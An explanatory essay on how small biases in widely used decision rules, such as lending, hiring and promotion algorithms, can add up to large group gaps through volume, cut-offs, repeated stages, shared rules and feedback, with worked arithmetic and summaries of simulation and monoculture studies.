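# How small biases in one widely used algorithm add up to systemic discrimination

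## What does it mean for small biases to add up?

Banks, employers, websites and carmakers use software to make very large numbers of choices about people, such as who gets a loan, which applications a recruiter reads, whose listing comes first on a page, and how a car moves through traffic. Researchers and courts have long asked whether such software treats one group worse than another. A narrower question is whether a difference between two groups that is too small to notice in any one case can add up to a large gap once the same software has handled millions of cases.

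In an invented example, a lender's software approves 50% of applicants from group A and 49% of applicants from group B. If 10 million people from group B apply, 4.9 million are approved, which is 100,000 fewer than the 5 million who would be approved at group A's rate.

The bias shows up in the totals but not in any single refusal. The software refuses 51 of every 100 applicants from B, and it would have refused 50 at A's rate. So, on the simplest reading, a refused applicant from B has about a 1 in 51 chance of having been refused only because of B's higher rate, and nothing in the file distinguishes that person from the other 50.

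Whether 100,000 is a lot depends on the comparison. It is a city's worth of people without loans, and it is one applicant in a hundred. The other 99 get the same answer they would have got at A's rate. Both descriptions are correct, and some of the disagreement about such systems arises because people differ on which one they find more natural.

### Rates, ratios and the four-fifths rule

A decision rule is a fixed procedure, usually software, that turns facts about a person or situation into a score or a choice. The lender's software is one example, and so is a paper form that gives two points for a diploma and one for a driving licence. The same arithmetic would apply to the form if enough offices used it.

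Individual bias is a systematic difference in how a rule scores or treats comparable members of two groups in a single decision. The difference must be systematic, so a rule that misses by a few points at random, too high as often as too low and equally for both groups, is inaccurate but not biased in this sense. "Comparable" is harder to define, because people disagree about which facts make two applicants alike.

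The group gap is the difference in outcomes between two groups over all decisions, whatever its cause. Measuring it usually starts with each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who get the favourable outcome. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. For group B, that is 49 divided by 50, or 0.98.

The impact ratio is best known from the four-fifths rule, a US guideline for hiring and promotion procedures. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, adopted it together with other federal agencies. The agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, or a ratio below 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a gap in selection rates that is large enough, and statistically firm enough, to call for scrutiny (EEOC, 1978).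 If A's rate is 50%, B's rate would have to fall below 40% to meet that threshold, so a rate of 49% is far above it. The ratio also ignores the number of applicants. It is 0.98 for a shop with 100 applicants from each group, where the gap amounts to one person, and it is still 0.98 with ten million applicants from each group.

The guidelines do not treat 0.8 as a strict cutoff, though. Smaller differences can count as adverse impact if they are significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and larger ones may not count if they are based on small numbers or if special recruiting has produced an unusual pool of applicants. In the invented example, the statistical part of that test is easy to meet, because if ten million people from A apply as well, chance alone would almost never produce a gap of even a tenth of a percentage point. Whether the gap is significant in practical terms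 is a judgement that the number of applicants doesn't settle.

The calculation also normally covers one employer's selection process at a time, so a small gap that recurs at a thousand employers appears as a thousand separate small gaps. However, EEOC guidelines allow a limited form of adding up when an employer's figures indicate adverse impact but are too small to be reliable. Evidence may then come from a longer period, or from the same procedure used in the same way elsewhere.

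In June, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that these guidelines are unconstitutional. The EEOC plans to rescind them, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Rescinding them would not change the underlying statute. Anyone could still calculate the impact ratio, which is simple division.

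### Why a gap does not prove a bias

Nothing so far shows that the lender's rule is biased, because the two groups may differ in the trait that the lender wants to measure. If 50% of A's applicants and 49% of B's would repay a loan, a rule that approved exactly the people who would repay would produce this gap. The US Supreme Court made a similar point about workforces in 1989, when it said that statistical imbalances can have a "myriad of innocent causes" (quoted by the Office of Legal Counsel).

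An appendix to *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) turns the distinction into bookkeeping. Describe each job applicant by a set of facts, x. Let p(x) be the share of the advantaged group with those facts, q(x) the share of the disadvantaged group, and f(x) how productive people with those facts really are. The true difference between the two groups' averages is then

D(f) = Σ [p(x) − q(x)] · f(x)

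with the sum running over every possible x. Put the rule's score in place of f(x), and the same sum gives the difference in average scores. The two results need not agree. The appendix traces whatever separates them to three design choices: which facts the rule takes in, which outcome it predicts, and how its makers trained it. Take those away and D(f) remains, which the paper calls structural disadvantage.

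Suppose, again with invented numbers, that borrowers' true reliability on a scale of 100 averages 63 in group A and 60 in group B. The lender's rule measures reliability correctly but then deducts two points from anyone who lives in certain districts, even though address has nothing to do with repayment in this example. A quarter of group A and three-quarters of group B live in those districts. The deduction therefore lowers group A's average by half a point, to 62.5, and group B's by a point and a half, to 58.5.

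Of the four-point gap in scores, three points reflect a real difference in reliability and one comes from the deduction. It would be wrong for a critic to blame the rule for the whole gap, or for a lender to ignore the point it adds.

An auditor who compares only average scores can just as easily make the opposite error and miss a bias that exists. If B had been slightly more reliable than A, with an average of 61 against A's 60, both groups would have had an average score of 59.5, even though the individual bias was still one point.

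It also matters where the three points come from. A real difference in reliability may result from lower pay or worse schools, which may partly stem from earlier discrimination. A rule that measures the difference correctly is not biased in the sense used here, but it can still help prolong the disadvantage. This is one reason people who agree on every number may disagree about whether the outcome is fair.

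### Bias without group membership

The lender in this example asked applicants for their addresses, but not which group they belonged to. An address can act as a proxy, a fact that partly stands in for group membership because the two are correlated. Schools, first names and breaks in employment can do the same, and several facts that each reveal little about a person's group can reveal a lot together. So deleting the "sex" or "race" column from a lender's data doesn't guarantee that the resulting rule treats the groups alike.

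Many proxies are harder to deal with than the address in the example because they carry real information. Suppose a large factory has closed in those districts and people who live there do repay slightly less often. Some deduction is then right on average, and a rule that ignored the address would make more mistakes overall. But the deduction is still wrong for the steady earners who live there, and if the groups are of similar size, most of those steady earners belong to B.

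That person is comparable to a steady earner from across town if we judge them by what they will do, but not if we judge them by what the lender can observe, because their addresses differ and an address has some predictive value. Someone who uses the first standard will find individual bias in the rule, while someone who uses the second may find none in the same data. Any claim about the size of a rule's bias depends on which standard is used, whether or not the person making the claim mentions it.

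### Direct, indirect and systemic discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of the group they belong to. Indirect discrimination means applying a policy that looks neutral but harms one group more than others, without sufficient justification. US lawyers call these disparate treatment and disparate impact. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) informally defines disparate impact as adversely affecting one protected class more than another "even if by an ostensibly neutral policy". Courts attach further conditions to both kinds of discrimination.

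Systemic discrimination is a lasting disadvantage to a group that arises from how a whole system of decisions works, with or without intent. One lender's pointless address deduction may be indirect discrimination. If most lenders make the same deduction year after year, so that a refused applicant from B has no better lender to turn to, the disadvantage comes from the lending market as a whole and can start to be called systemic. The 100,000 missing approvals would not be enough to show this without knowing what caused them, whether they persist, and what other options the applicants had.

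### What a "preference" is in software

Writers on this subject often speak of an algorithm's preferences. They mean a weight or an ordering built into the rule, such as a two-point deduction for certain addresses, not a desire.

*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) retells an old example from Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's account of bias in computer systems. They imagined a reservation system built for a group of airlines that all fly national routes. The system ranks connections on a single airline above those that involve a change of airline, which causes no systematic unfairness among the original airlines. But if international airlines join, the same ranking pushes them down the screen, because their passengers more often need a second carrier to finish the journey. This can happen without anyone changing the code or intending to harm the new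 airlines.

In *Three Types of Structural Discrimination Introduced by Autonomous Vehicles*, the legal scholar Hin-Yan Liu (2018) argues that when many self-driving cars run the same code, a preference in that code can repeatedly shift risk onto the same kinds of people, even if each individual decision is defensible.

### Five routes from a small bias to a large gap

A small bias can grow into a large gap in five ways, and real systems often combine them.

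- Volume: the more cases a rule decides, the more people lose out from the same small difference in rates.
- Cut-offs: when only scores above a certain line succeed, a slight shift in one group's scores can remove a large share of its members from those who pass.
- Repetition: a person who has to get through many decisions can meet the same small disadvantage at each of them.
- Shared rules: when many organisations use the same rule or similar ones, an applicant whom one of them refuses is more likely to hear the same from the rest.
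- Feedback: a rule's past decisions change the data on which its later decisions rest, so that an early disadvantage can help to produce the next one.

Volume is the simplest of these routes and the easiest to overrate. It increases the number of people affected but not the rate, so the gap in the lending example is one percentage point whether a hundred people apply or ten million. Human decisions can add up in the same way. If ten thousand loan officers each approved applicants from B one percentage point less often, B would lose the same 100,000 loans over the same ten million applications. The reasons to worry about decision rules in particular must therefore come from the other routes. Cut-offs, repetition and feedback can widen the gap, while shared rules can concentrate refusals on the same people even if the gap between the groups doesn't change.

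Under some conditions, each route adds little. A cut-off has little effect if almost everyone clears it. Later decisions can make up for earlier ones, and new data sometimes corrects a mistake instead of entrenching it. Most importantly, biases add up only when they favor the same group. If one lender's rule puts group B a point behind, and another lender with just as many applicants has a rule that puts group A a point behind, both rules are biased, but the two groups come out level across the two lenders.

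## How large a gap can a small bias produce?

Cut-offs and repetition can turn a slight difference in scores into a wide difference in outcomes. The size of that difference is easy to calculate from the bell curve. It is harder to tell whether the assumptions behind this calculation hold in real organisations, and whether they hold better or worse when software does the scoring.

### Cut-offs

Suppose a rule scores everyone in groups A and B. Each group's scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with the same spread, but B's average is 0.2 standard deviations lower. (The standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from their average. If it is 10 points, B's average is two points lower.) W. W. Norton's *Methods Used to Study Sex/Gender Similarities and Differences* labels a difference of this size "small" and puts the overlap between two such curves at 92%. If you pick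 one person at random from each group, the one from A will have the higher score only 56% of the time.

Now admit everyone above a line. The result depends on where the line is.

| Share of A admitted | Share of B admitted | Impact ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86.0% | 0.96 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 42.1% | 0.84 | 7.9 |
| 20% | 14.9% | 0.74 | 5.1 |
| 5% | 3.25% | 0.65 | 1.75 |
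| 1% | 0.58% | 0.58 | 0.42 |

When half of group A is admitted, the impact ratio is above the four-fifths threshold, but it drops below 0.8 once the rule admits fewer than about 36% of A. An employer could therefore fall below the threshold just by cutting the number of places, with the same rule and the same applicants. The stricter the selection, the less bias it takes to lower the ratio to 0.8. The shift required is about 0.25 standard deviations when 50% of A is admitted and about 0.11 when 5% is admitted.

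The reason is the shape of the curve. At a distance of x standard deviations above A's average, the height of A's curve is proportional to exp(−x²/2). B's curve has the same formula with x + 0.2 in place of x. Dividing one by the other gives

B's height ÷ A's height = exp(−0.2x − 0.02)

If the groups are the same size, there are 98 people from B for every 100 from A at A's average score. Two standard deviations above that average there are 66, and three above it there are 54. A bell curve falls faster relative to its height the further out you go, so shifting B's curve toward lower scores by a fixed amount reduces B's numbers by a larger proportion at higher scores. A strict cut-off admits only people with high scores, where that reduction is largest.

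The gap in percentage points, shown in the last column of the table, is instead widest at middling cut-offs and shrinks as selection gets stricter. With 10,000 applicants from each group, B gets 793 fewer places than A when half of A gets in, and 42 fewer when 1% of A does. More people therefore lose out at a middling cut-off, but the ratio matters more for who ends up in a small number of powerful jobs.

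A small bias can also produce a large gap at a lenient cut-off. If the rule refuses 10% of A and 14% of B, the impact ratio is 0.96, but it refuses people from B 40% more often. When the rule decides whose bank account to close, refusal is the rare and serious event, so the gap that matters is in the lower tail, which the impact ratio barely reflects.

I would trust the bottom row of the table least. Real scores seldom follow a bell curve exactly, especially far from the average, where there are few people to check the curve against. If the upper tail fell off exponentially instead, with the same standard deviation, a shift of 0.2 would give a ratio of 0.82 at every cut-off in that tail. The magnification comes from the bell curve's unusually thin tails. The table would be the same if the shift were a real difference between the groups rather than a bias.

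### Repeated stages

A job applicant may have to get past a form, a test, a video interview and two meetings. For each stage, take B's pass rate among those who reached it and divide by A's. The ratio for the whole process is the product of these stage ratios:

overall ratio = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

If B passes every stage at 95% of A's rate, the overall ratio is 0.77 after five stages and 0.60 after ten. At a stage that half of A passes, a shift of only about 0.06 standard deviations produces a ratio of 0.95. Each stage would easily clear the four-fifths threshold, so an auditor who checked the stages one at a time would find nothing to report, even though the five-stage process as a whole falls short. With a ratio of 0.98 at each stage, as in the lending example in the previous section, the overall ratio would fall below 0.8 after twelve stages.

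This calculation makes the strong assumptions that the ratio is the same at every stage and that no stage corrects an earlier one. People from B who pass a biased stage had to meet a higher standard than people from A, so they are on average slightly better than those who passed from A and should do better on a fair test later.

A later stage can sometimes fully correct an early bias. Suppose two groups, A and B, have equal ability, and an opening stage deducts 0.2 standard deviations from B's scores and passes half of A. It passes 42% of B, a ratio of 0.84. A perfectly accurate and unbiased test then picks everyone in the top 5% by ability. The opening stage removed none of these people, because the deduction only eliminated B candidates just above the middle. The final test passes 10% of the remaining A candidates and 11.9% of the remaining B candidates, a ratio of 1.19. Since 0.84 × 1.19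 is 1, the two groups succeed at the same overall rate. Real tests are noisier, so they usually correct only part of the early bias.

The multiplication also fails if an organisation reuses a score. Anyone who passed a threshold the first time will pass the same threshold again, so the second check removes nobody and its ratio is 1. The losses multiply only if each stage involves a new judgement that is biased in the same direction.

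### A small bias in hiring

In *Bias in context*, Hardy, Tey and colleagues (2022) estimated the practical effect of bias on hiring across a wide range of scenarios. They concluded that small biases in evaluations have big consequences, though they note that organisational scholars still disagree about whether bias threatens fair hiring in modern workplaces.

Suppose a million people apply to an employer, half of them women, and the employer hires the 5% with the highest scores. Suppose also that a bias against women explains 2.2% of the variance in those scores.

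"Variance explained" is a common way to report such biases, and it makes them sound tiny. In its simplest form, a biased score looks like this:

score = e − d·w

Here w is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and e is everything else that goes into the score, including qualifications and luck, scaled to a standard deviation of 1. If there are as many women as men, the share of the variance due to gender is d² ÷ (d² + 4). A shift of d = 0.30 gives 0.09 ÷ 4.09, or 2.2%. Squaring a number well below 1 makes it much smaller, so a shift of almost a third of a standard deviation accounts for only about 2% of the variance.

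With that shift and normally distributed scores, the employer hires 6.5% of the men and 3.5% of the women. About 32,500 of the 50,000 jobs go to men and 17,500 to women. Women have about half the odds of getting a job that men have, with an odds ratio of 0.52. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.)

The table below shows how the impact ratio changes with a smaller bias or looser selection. It uses the same arithmetic, based on the normal curve and equal numbers of men and women. The percentages at the top refer to all applicants together, so the middle row differs slightly from the earlier table.

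| Bias (share of variance) | 5% hired | 20% hired | 50% hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.30 (2.2%) | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| d = 0.20 (1.0%) | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| d = 0.10 (0.25%) | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

Much therefore depends on whether 0.30 is realistic, and some evidence suggests a lower figure. *Gender Differences in Performance and Development Potential and Resulting Impacts on Promotions* (Kordsmeyer, Godehardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 93 samples (95,882 people) in which the performance ratings of men and women differed by only 0.04 standard deviations. If 5% of applicants were hired, a shift of that size would give an impact ratio of about 0.92. But ratings of existing staff differ from judgements of strangers' applications and, as with the lender's scores, a small difference in averages can hide a larger bias.

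### Simulated careers

Careers combine both routes, because every promotion is a cut-off and reaching the top takes several. *Male-Female Differences: A Computer Simulation* (Martell, Lane and Emrich, *American Psychologist*, 1996) modeled a company with eight levels, from 500 jobs at the bottom to 10 at the top. Employees left at random, and the best-rated people from the level below filled the vacancies. In the simulation, a small bias favoring men in performance ratings could, on its own, leave men dominating the upper levels.

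Du, Nordell and Joseph (2021), in *Insidious Nonetheless*, kept the eight-level company and replaced the general bias with six specific ones, each drawn from earlier research. Their simulated employees work on projects, which are equally likely to succeed or fail. A success raises an employee's "perceived promotability" and a failure lowers it. After 24 rounds of projects, a randomly chosen 15% of the staff at every level leave, and the employees with the highest perceived promotability move up. Recruits at the bottom level are equally likely to be men or women.

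Women in this company get less credit for a success and more blame for a failure, whether they work alone or with a man. Some complain and lose more credit for it. Women also need 20% more successes than men to get a "stretch" project, a rare assignment that counts about three times as much as a normal one. Du and colleagues set the bias in project credit at 2.2% of the variance, the same figure as in the invented hiring example above. In practice, a woman loses about 3% of the credit for an average project.

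Every level stayed half male and half female with all six biases switched off, but men held 84% of the top jobs with all six switched on in the version published in 2022. There are only ten of those jobs, so that is eight or nine men and one or two women. Women would end up with the same share if they won each of the seven promotions at about 79% of men's rate.

The model's numbers help to explain how a 3% loss of credit can have this effect. A man who works only on individual projects gains about 10 points for a success and loses about 10 for a failure. A woman doing the same work gains 0.3 points less for a success and loses 0.3 points more for a failure, so she falls 0.3 points further behind with every project. By the first promotion round she is 7.2 points behind on average. Luck matters far more at this stage, because random successes and failures spread people's totals with a standard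 deviation of about 49 points, which makes her lag only 0.15 standard deviations.

Over time, though, the bias adds up faster than the effects of luck, which partly cancel out. After ten promotion rounds the lag has grown tenfold, to 72 points, while the spread from luck has only about tripled, to 155, so the lag is now 0.46 standard deviations. Competition also gets tougher near the top. I estimate that about a third of the remaining entry-level staff move up in each round, but only about 4% of those one step below the top do, so the lag has grown by the time employees face the stricter cut-off.

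Du and colleagues found that small, frequent biases affected the company more than large, rare ones. Missing a stretch project could change one woman's career, and it affected the balance at the very top, but it happened too rarely to change the balance at every level. They also found that women at the top had a better record of successes than their male peers, as one would expect if women had to meet a higher standard, so a company that looked only at its senior staff might conclude that it was treating women generously.

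These results come from a model, not from measurements of a real company. Du and colleagues based the size of the credit bias on earlier research, but they knew of no evidence for several other settings. They also point out that real biases may be larger, smaller or less consistent than the ones in their model. They show that small biases could produce gaps about as large as those in real firms, but not that they do.

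### What the promotion result depends on

Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024), in *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process*, rebuilt the 1996 simulation to identify its assumptions. They could reproduce the advantage for men only if the difference between men's and women's average ratings stayed constant, the spread of ratings was the same in both groups, and people left the company at random, at a low and steady rate. Even then, the advantage took decades of typical promotion cycles to appear.

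I think this is the most useful criticism of the argument because it shows which assumptions the conclusion depends on. For example, some of the results in *Insidious Nonetheless* describe the company after 20 promotion cycles. With a promotion round every year or two, those results depend on nobody noticing the bias, replacing the rating system or changing the law for 20 to 40 years.

Departures matter because a lag can build up only in people who stay. If 15% of employees leave in each round, about one in five is still there after ten rounds. Meldgin and colleagues found that the cumulative effect was larger when fewer people left and smaller when departures were more closely tied to good or poor performance. One plausible reason is that the high scorers who leave for better jobs include many of the people who gained most from the bias.

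More surprisingly, they found that a difference in the variance of the two groups' ratings could often matter more than a difference in the averages. Suppose two groups have the same average, but B's scores have a standard deviation 10% smaller than A's. A cut-off at the average produces no gap. A cut-off that admits 5% of A gives an impact ratio of 0.68, close to the 0.65 produced by shifting B's whole curve down by 0.2. A cut-off that admits 1% of A gives a ratio of 0.49, a larger gap than the shift produces at that cut-off.

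An earlier simulation supports the same conclusion. *Simulating Gender Stratification* (Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich, 2007) compared several explanations for the shortage of women at the top. A bonus for men in performance evaluations had the strongest effect, and giving men's scores a wider spread produced a similar pattern. Career delays for women, or women leaving more often, had a strong effect only when evaluations were also biased.

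Meldgin and colleagues conclude that developing talent and recognising high performers might do more for women at the top of a firm than programmes to reduce bias in evaluations. That follows if the difference in spread drives the gap in a given firm. But the spread of ratings can also result from biased evaluation, for instance if managers hesitate to give women the highest marks. Correcting that would both reduce bias and recognise talent.

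### One real company

A study by Kordsmeyer and colleagues provides a check against real promotions. It examined the 2021 appraisals of 20,199 employees at a wholesale company headquartered in Europe. Managers rated each person's potential for development on a three-point scale, and men's ratings averaged 0.22 standard deviations higher than women's. In the months that followed, the company promoted 4.38% of the men and 3.78% of the women, so the women's rate was 0.86 times the men's. At the men's rate, women would have received about 57 more promotions.

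If the company had ranked everyone by a normally distributed score with that same shift and promoted the top few per cent, the ratio would have been about 0.61. The real gap was much smaller because promotion also depended on many other things. The correlation between the potential rating and promotion was only 0.16. On a rough conversion, that reduces the effective shift from 0.22 to about 0.08 standard deviations, which gives a ratio of about 0.84. So the cut-off arithmetic comes fairly close to the real ratio once it allows for how little the rating counted.

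Kordsmeyer and colleagues found no significant effect of gender on promotion once they accounted for either type of rating. The study can't show whether the ratings themselves were fair. The difference in potential ratings was no longer statistically significant when they allowed for differences among the company's 43 subsidiaries, so part of it may reflect where men and women worked.

A promotion rate for women that is 0.86 times the men's rate in one round is well within the four-fifths guideline. If that ratio recurred at each of seven promotions, women would reach the top at about 0.36 times the men's rate. Nobody can tell from one round of appraisals whether it would recur.

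### Would software behave like the simulated managers?

These simulations, like the wholesale company's appraisals, involve people judging other people. A fixed software rule would meet some of the conditions better than managers who change over time, and others worse.

Of the conditions that Meldgin and colleagues identified, an algorithm best meets the one that requires a difference in average ratings to stay constant for years. Managers differ from one another, change their minds and move on, and some of them favour women. At the wholesale company, for example, men's advantage in potential ratings was larger when the manager was a man. A rule that deducts two points for certain addresses, by contrast, applies to every applicant with one of those addresses until someone changes it, so software that nobody updates will usually meet the condition. Most organisations do update their software,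 however, and each new version may bring a different bias or none.

A more consistent rule can also widen the gap between groups, even if it makes fewer mistakes overall. The gap at a cut-off depends on the size of the bias relative to the spread of scores, and part of the spread in human ratings is random error. Suppose that ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points, and that a more consistent rule reduces this to 8 by removing some of the error, but keeps a two-point deduction for group B. The shift grows from 0.2 to 0.25 standard deviations. With 5% of group A admitted, the impact ratio falls from 0.65 to 0.58.

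Software is also more likely than a manager to apply a strict cut-off. At the wholesale company, ratings were only weakly linked to promotion, and other considerations reduced the gap. If a program rejects every application below a certain score before anyone reads it, no other considerations can reduce the gap at that stage, so the simple cut-off calculation applies.

A person who reviews the program's recommendations may pass on some of the bias that the review was supposed to catch. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues report that biased recommendations from a language model altered people's decisions in a résumé-screening experiment with 528 participants.

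Software may well fail to meet the condition of equal spread. A rule that predicts from data tends to place people close to the average when it has little information about them. If it has less information about group B, B's scores will bunch together even when their average is right. Under a strict cut-off, this bunching hurts B in the way the 10% example showed, and an audit of average scores would miss the harm. Under a lenient cut-off, the bunching helps B because fewer of its members score in the bottom tail.

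How quickly a small bias adds up depends on how many decisions each person goes through, and a program that decides millions of cases may decide only one about any given applicant. Software doesn't make promotions more frequent, so the gaps in the promotion models would still take decades to build up. Other decisions come much faster. A job seeker can send a hundred applications in a month, and a seller's listing may appear in thousands of searches in a day. But when the same rule scores a hundred applications from the same facts, the results aren't independent, so the stage ratios don't simply multiply. The applicant gets much the same answer each time, which is a separate problem that depends on how closely different employers' decisions are correlated.

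The condition about random departures has no clear counterpart outside a company. Rejected applicants don't leave at random, since some give up and others look for an employer or lender that uses a different rule, if there is one. If past outcomes also affect later scores, a bias that starts out constant may grow or fade.

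## What changes when one rule replaces many separate deciders?

Applying elsewhere helps a rejected applicant only if the deciders differ. Algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, affects both the size of the gap between groups and whether the same people are rejected every time.

### The average of many biases

Suppose there are n lenders of equal size. A lender's bias is its approval rate for applicants from group A minus its approval rate for comparable applicants from group B, in percentage points, so a negative bias favours B. Suppose also that each lender's bias is a random draw from the distribution of biases it might have had, with mean m and standard deviation s. The correlation between any two lenders' biases is r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match.

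Group B as a whole faces the average of these biases, and the mean of that average is m. To find its variance (the standard deviation squared), start with the sum of the biases. Each lender adds s² to the variance of the sum, and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of lenders adds r·s². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which gives

variance of the average bias = s²(1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

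The table shows the standard deviation of the average, in percentage points, when s is 5.

| Correlation r | 10 lenders | 100 lenders | 1,000 lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If the biases are unrelated, lenient lenders offset harsh ones, and having 100 lenders reduces the spread in their average bias from five points to half a point. At a correlation of 0.3, the first ten lenders provide most of the possible reduction and the next 990 add little, because the spread can't fall below s√r, where s is the spread for one lender and r is the correlation. Here that minimum is about 2.7 points. At a correlation of 1, the spread is the same as with a single lender.

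Adding lenders doesn't reduce m. If lenders share a prejudice that puts B three points behind on average, 100 lenders with otherwise unrelated biases will almost always produce a gap of between two and four points. One shared rule drawn from the same range has the same expected gap of three points. But if the biases follow a bell curve, there is a 27% chance that the rule favours B and a 16% chance that it puts B more than eight points behind. Replacing many deciders with one rule therefore makes the gap less predictable without changing its expected size.

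People usually argue for software on the grounds that it can reduce m, but this helps less if s stays the same. With m at 0 and s at 5, a single rule is as likely to favour B as A, but the gap in either direction averages four points, which is more than the prejudiced lenders produced. The rule therefore has to be reliably less biased, not just unbiased on average. One advantage is that there is only one rule to test. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, note that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when outcomes depend on one algorithm's ranking than when they emerge from many.

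Human decisions aren't independent either, because people often share biases. Hedden and Raghavan cite research in which hiring managers overrated physically attractive candidates and underrated candidates with non-native accents. Shared biases like these don't cancel out across many managers. Still, managers and firms differ in how biased they are. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, cite a finding that 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. Those firms were on average about three times as biased as the rest, so applicants could benefit from trying elsewhere. But the other firms still accounted for more than half of the bias, so the differences between firms didn't cancel it.

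### Refused by everyone

Suppose there are five lenders like the invented one, each refusing 50% of applicants from A and 51% from B, and everyone applies to all five. Systemic rejection happens when every decision-maker a person applied to rejects them. If the lenders decide independently, each at its usual rejection rate, this happens to 3.1% of A (0.5⁵) and 3.5% of B (0.51⁵). These expected rates are the independence baseline.

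If all five lenders adopt one rule, the share of applicants refused by every lender rises to 50% for group A and 51% for group B. With ten million applicants from each group, the total number of people who can't get a loan anywhere rises from about 660,000 to 10.1 million. The gap between the groups grows from about 33,000 people to 100,000, although no lender's refusal rate has changed.

That comparison exaggerates the effect of sharing a rule, because real lenders would agree about many applicants anyway. They all look at income and debt, and some applicants are poor risks for any lender.

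Bommasani and colleagues tested whether building models from shared components makes them fail the same people. They divided the rate at which every model failed the same person by the rate expected if the models failed independently, so a ratio of 1 meant no more overlap than chance. In one experiment, they trained models on German credit records and US census data, for tasks such as predicting whether someone had a job or health insurance. Some sets of models learned from the same records, and others from separate samples of the same data. Both kinds of sets had nearly identical error rates, but models trained on the same records generally failed the same individuals more often. For racial groups, the ratio stayed close to 1.

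Sharing a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks, gave mixed results. Failures overlapped more among image models trained from scratch than among those built on a common foundation model, the opposite of what Bommasani and colleagues had predicted. Among language models, the overlap depended on how the researchers had adapted the shared model. "Failure" in these experiments meant a wrong prediction, often on a different task for each model, which is quite different from five lenders refusing the same person.

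Connor Toups, Bommasani and others then examined nine commercial systems for text, images and speech, using 1.7 million data points from 2020 to 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023). In every setting, the systems all succeeded or all failed on the same case more often than the baseline predicted. When one system improved, it mainly helped people whom the other systems already handled correctly.

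They also compared three models with two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions. The models' results overlapped more than the baseline for darker skin and slightly less than the baseline for lighter skin, while the dermatologists showed no such disparity. These systems are now several generations old. Overlap above the baseline also doesn't identify its cause, since even unrelated models can fail on the same blurred photograph. Researchers also disagree about how to measure the overlap.

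### A fixed number of jobs

Hedden and Raghavan argue that, at least in hiring, the fear of systemic rejection rests on a mistake. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people will be left without a job whether or not the firms share a ranking. They credit this point to Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, who made it about jobs and college places in 2024. A candidate rejected by one firm can also be hired by the next firm using the same ranking, because the runner-up moves to the top of the list once the first firm has hired its favourite.

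Their smallest example has three candidates, here called X, Y and Z, and two firms that hire one person each. Firm 1 chooses first. Suppose nobody knows anything about the algorithms, so every ranking is equally likely.

A shared ranking has six possible orders. Z is left without a job in the two that put Z last, a chance of 2 in 6.

With separate rankings, there are 6 × 6 = 36 possible pairs of orders. Z loses out in two ways:

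- Firm 1 ranks X first (two orders) and Firm 2 ranks Y above Z (three orders), which makes six pairs.
- Firm 1 ranks Y first (two orders) and Firm 2 ranks X above Z (three orders), which makes another six.

The total is 12 in 36, or one in three again. Separate rankings are no safer for Z, even though two algorithms are less likely to both put Z last than one is, because Z can lose without being last on either list. If Firm 1's order is X, Z, Y and Firm 2's is Y, Z, X, both firms rank Z second and neither hires Z.

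The same reasoning applies to whole groups, but the result depends on what one assumes about the algorithms. If all rankings are equally likely, a group has the same chance of getting no jobs whether rankings are shared or separate. If every available algorithm puts all the members of some group at the bottom, a shared ranking is certain to shut a group out, while separate rankings may put different groups at the bottom and leave each of them some jobs. If no algorithm is that extreme, a shared ranking can't shut out a whole group, but separate rankings still could by bad luck. Hedden and Raghavan find none of these assumptions obviously more realistic than the others.

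This is a good answer to the claim that monoculture must leave more people jobless, but a weaker one to the worry about small biases, because a group can fall several points behind without losing every job. A fixed number of jobs determines how many people lose, but not how the losses are divided between A and B. If 100 employers have unrelated biases of about five points each, the biases nearly cancel, but if all 100 adopt one of those employers' rules, that rule's bias remains, even though the number of jobless people is unchanged. Before anyone knows which rule will be adopted, the expected gap is the same in both cases, as Hedden and Raghavan's symmetrical example would suggest, but the spread of possible gaps is ten times as wide under a single rule.

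A related worry is that a shared rule will reject the same people year after year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm responds to new qualifications and recent work, and that separate rankings can be just as likely to keep rejecting the same people. Suppose two firms each have one opening. Firm 1 ranks the candidates X, Y, Z and Firm 2 ranks them Z, Y, X, so Y gets no job. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, Y still gets no job. Had the firms shared a ranking, reversing it would have moved the person at the bottom to the top. The example shows that separate rankings don't guarantee turnover, but how often real rankings change is an empirical question.

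### Where the number is not fixed

The argument depends on there being a limited number of places and on each person taking only one, as with jobs. Hedden and Raghavan accept that the result changes if every firm hires anyone above a fixed score. A candidate then has a better chance with several different algorithms than with one. They object that this amounts to imagining more jobs, which is fair for employment but less so for an identity check, a fraud alarm or a licensing test, where nobody has set the number of people who may pass. In those cases, a shared error can increase the total number of people shut out.

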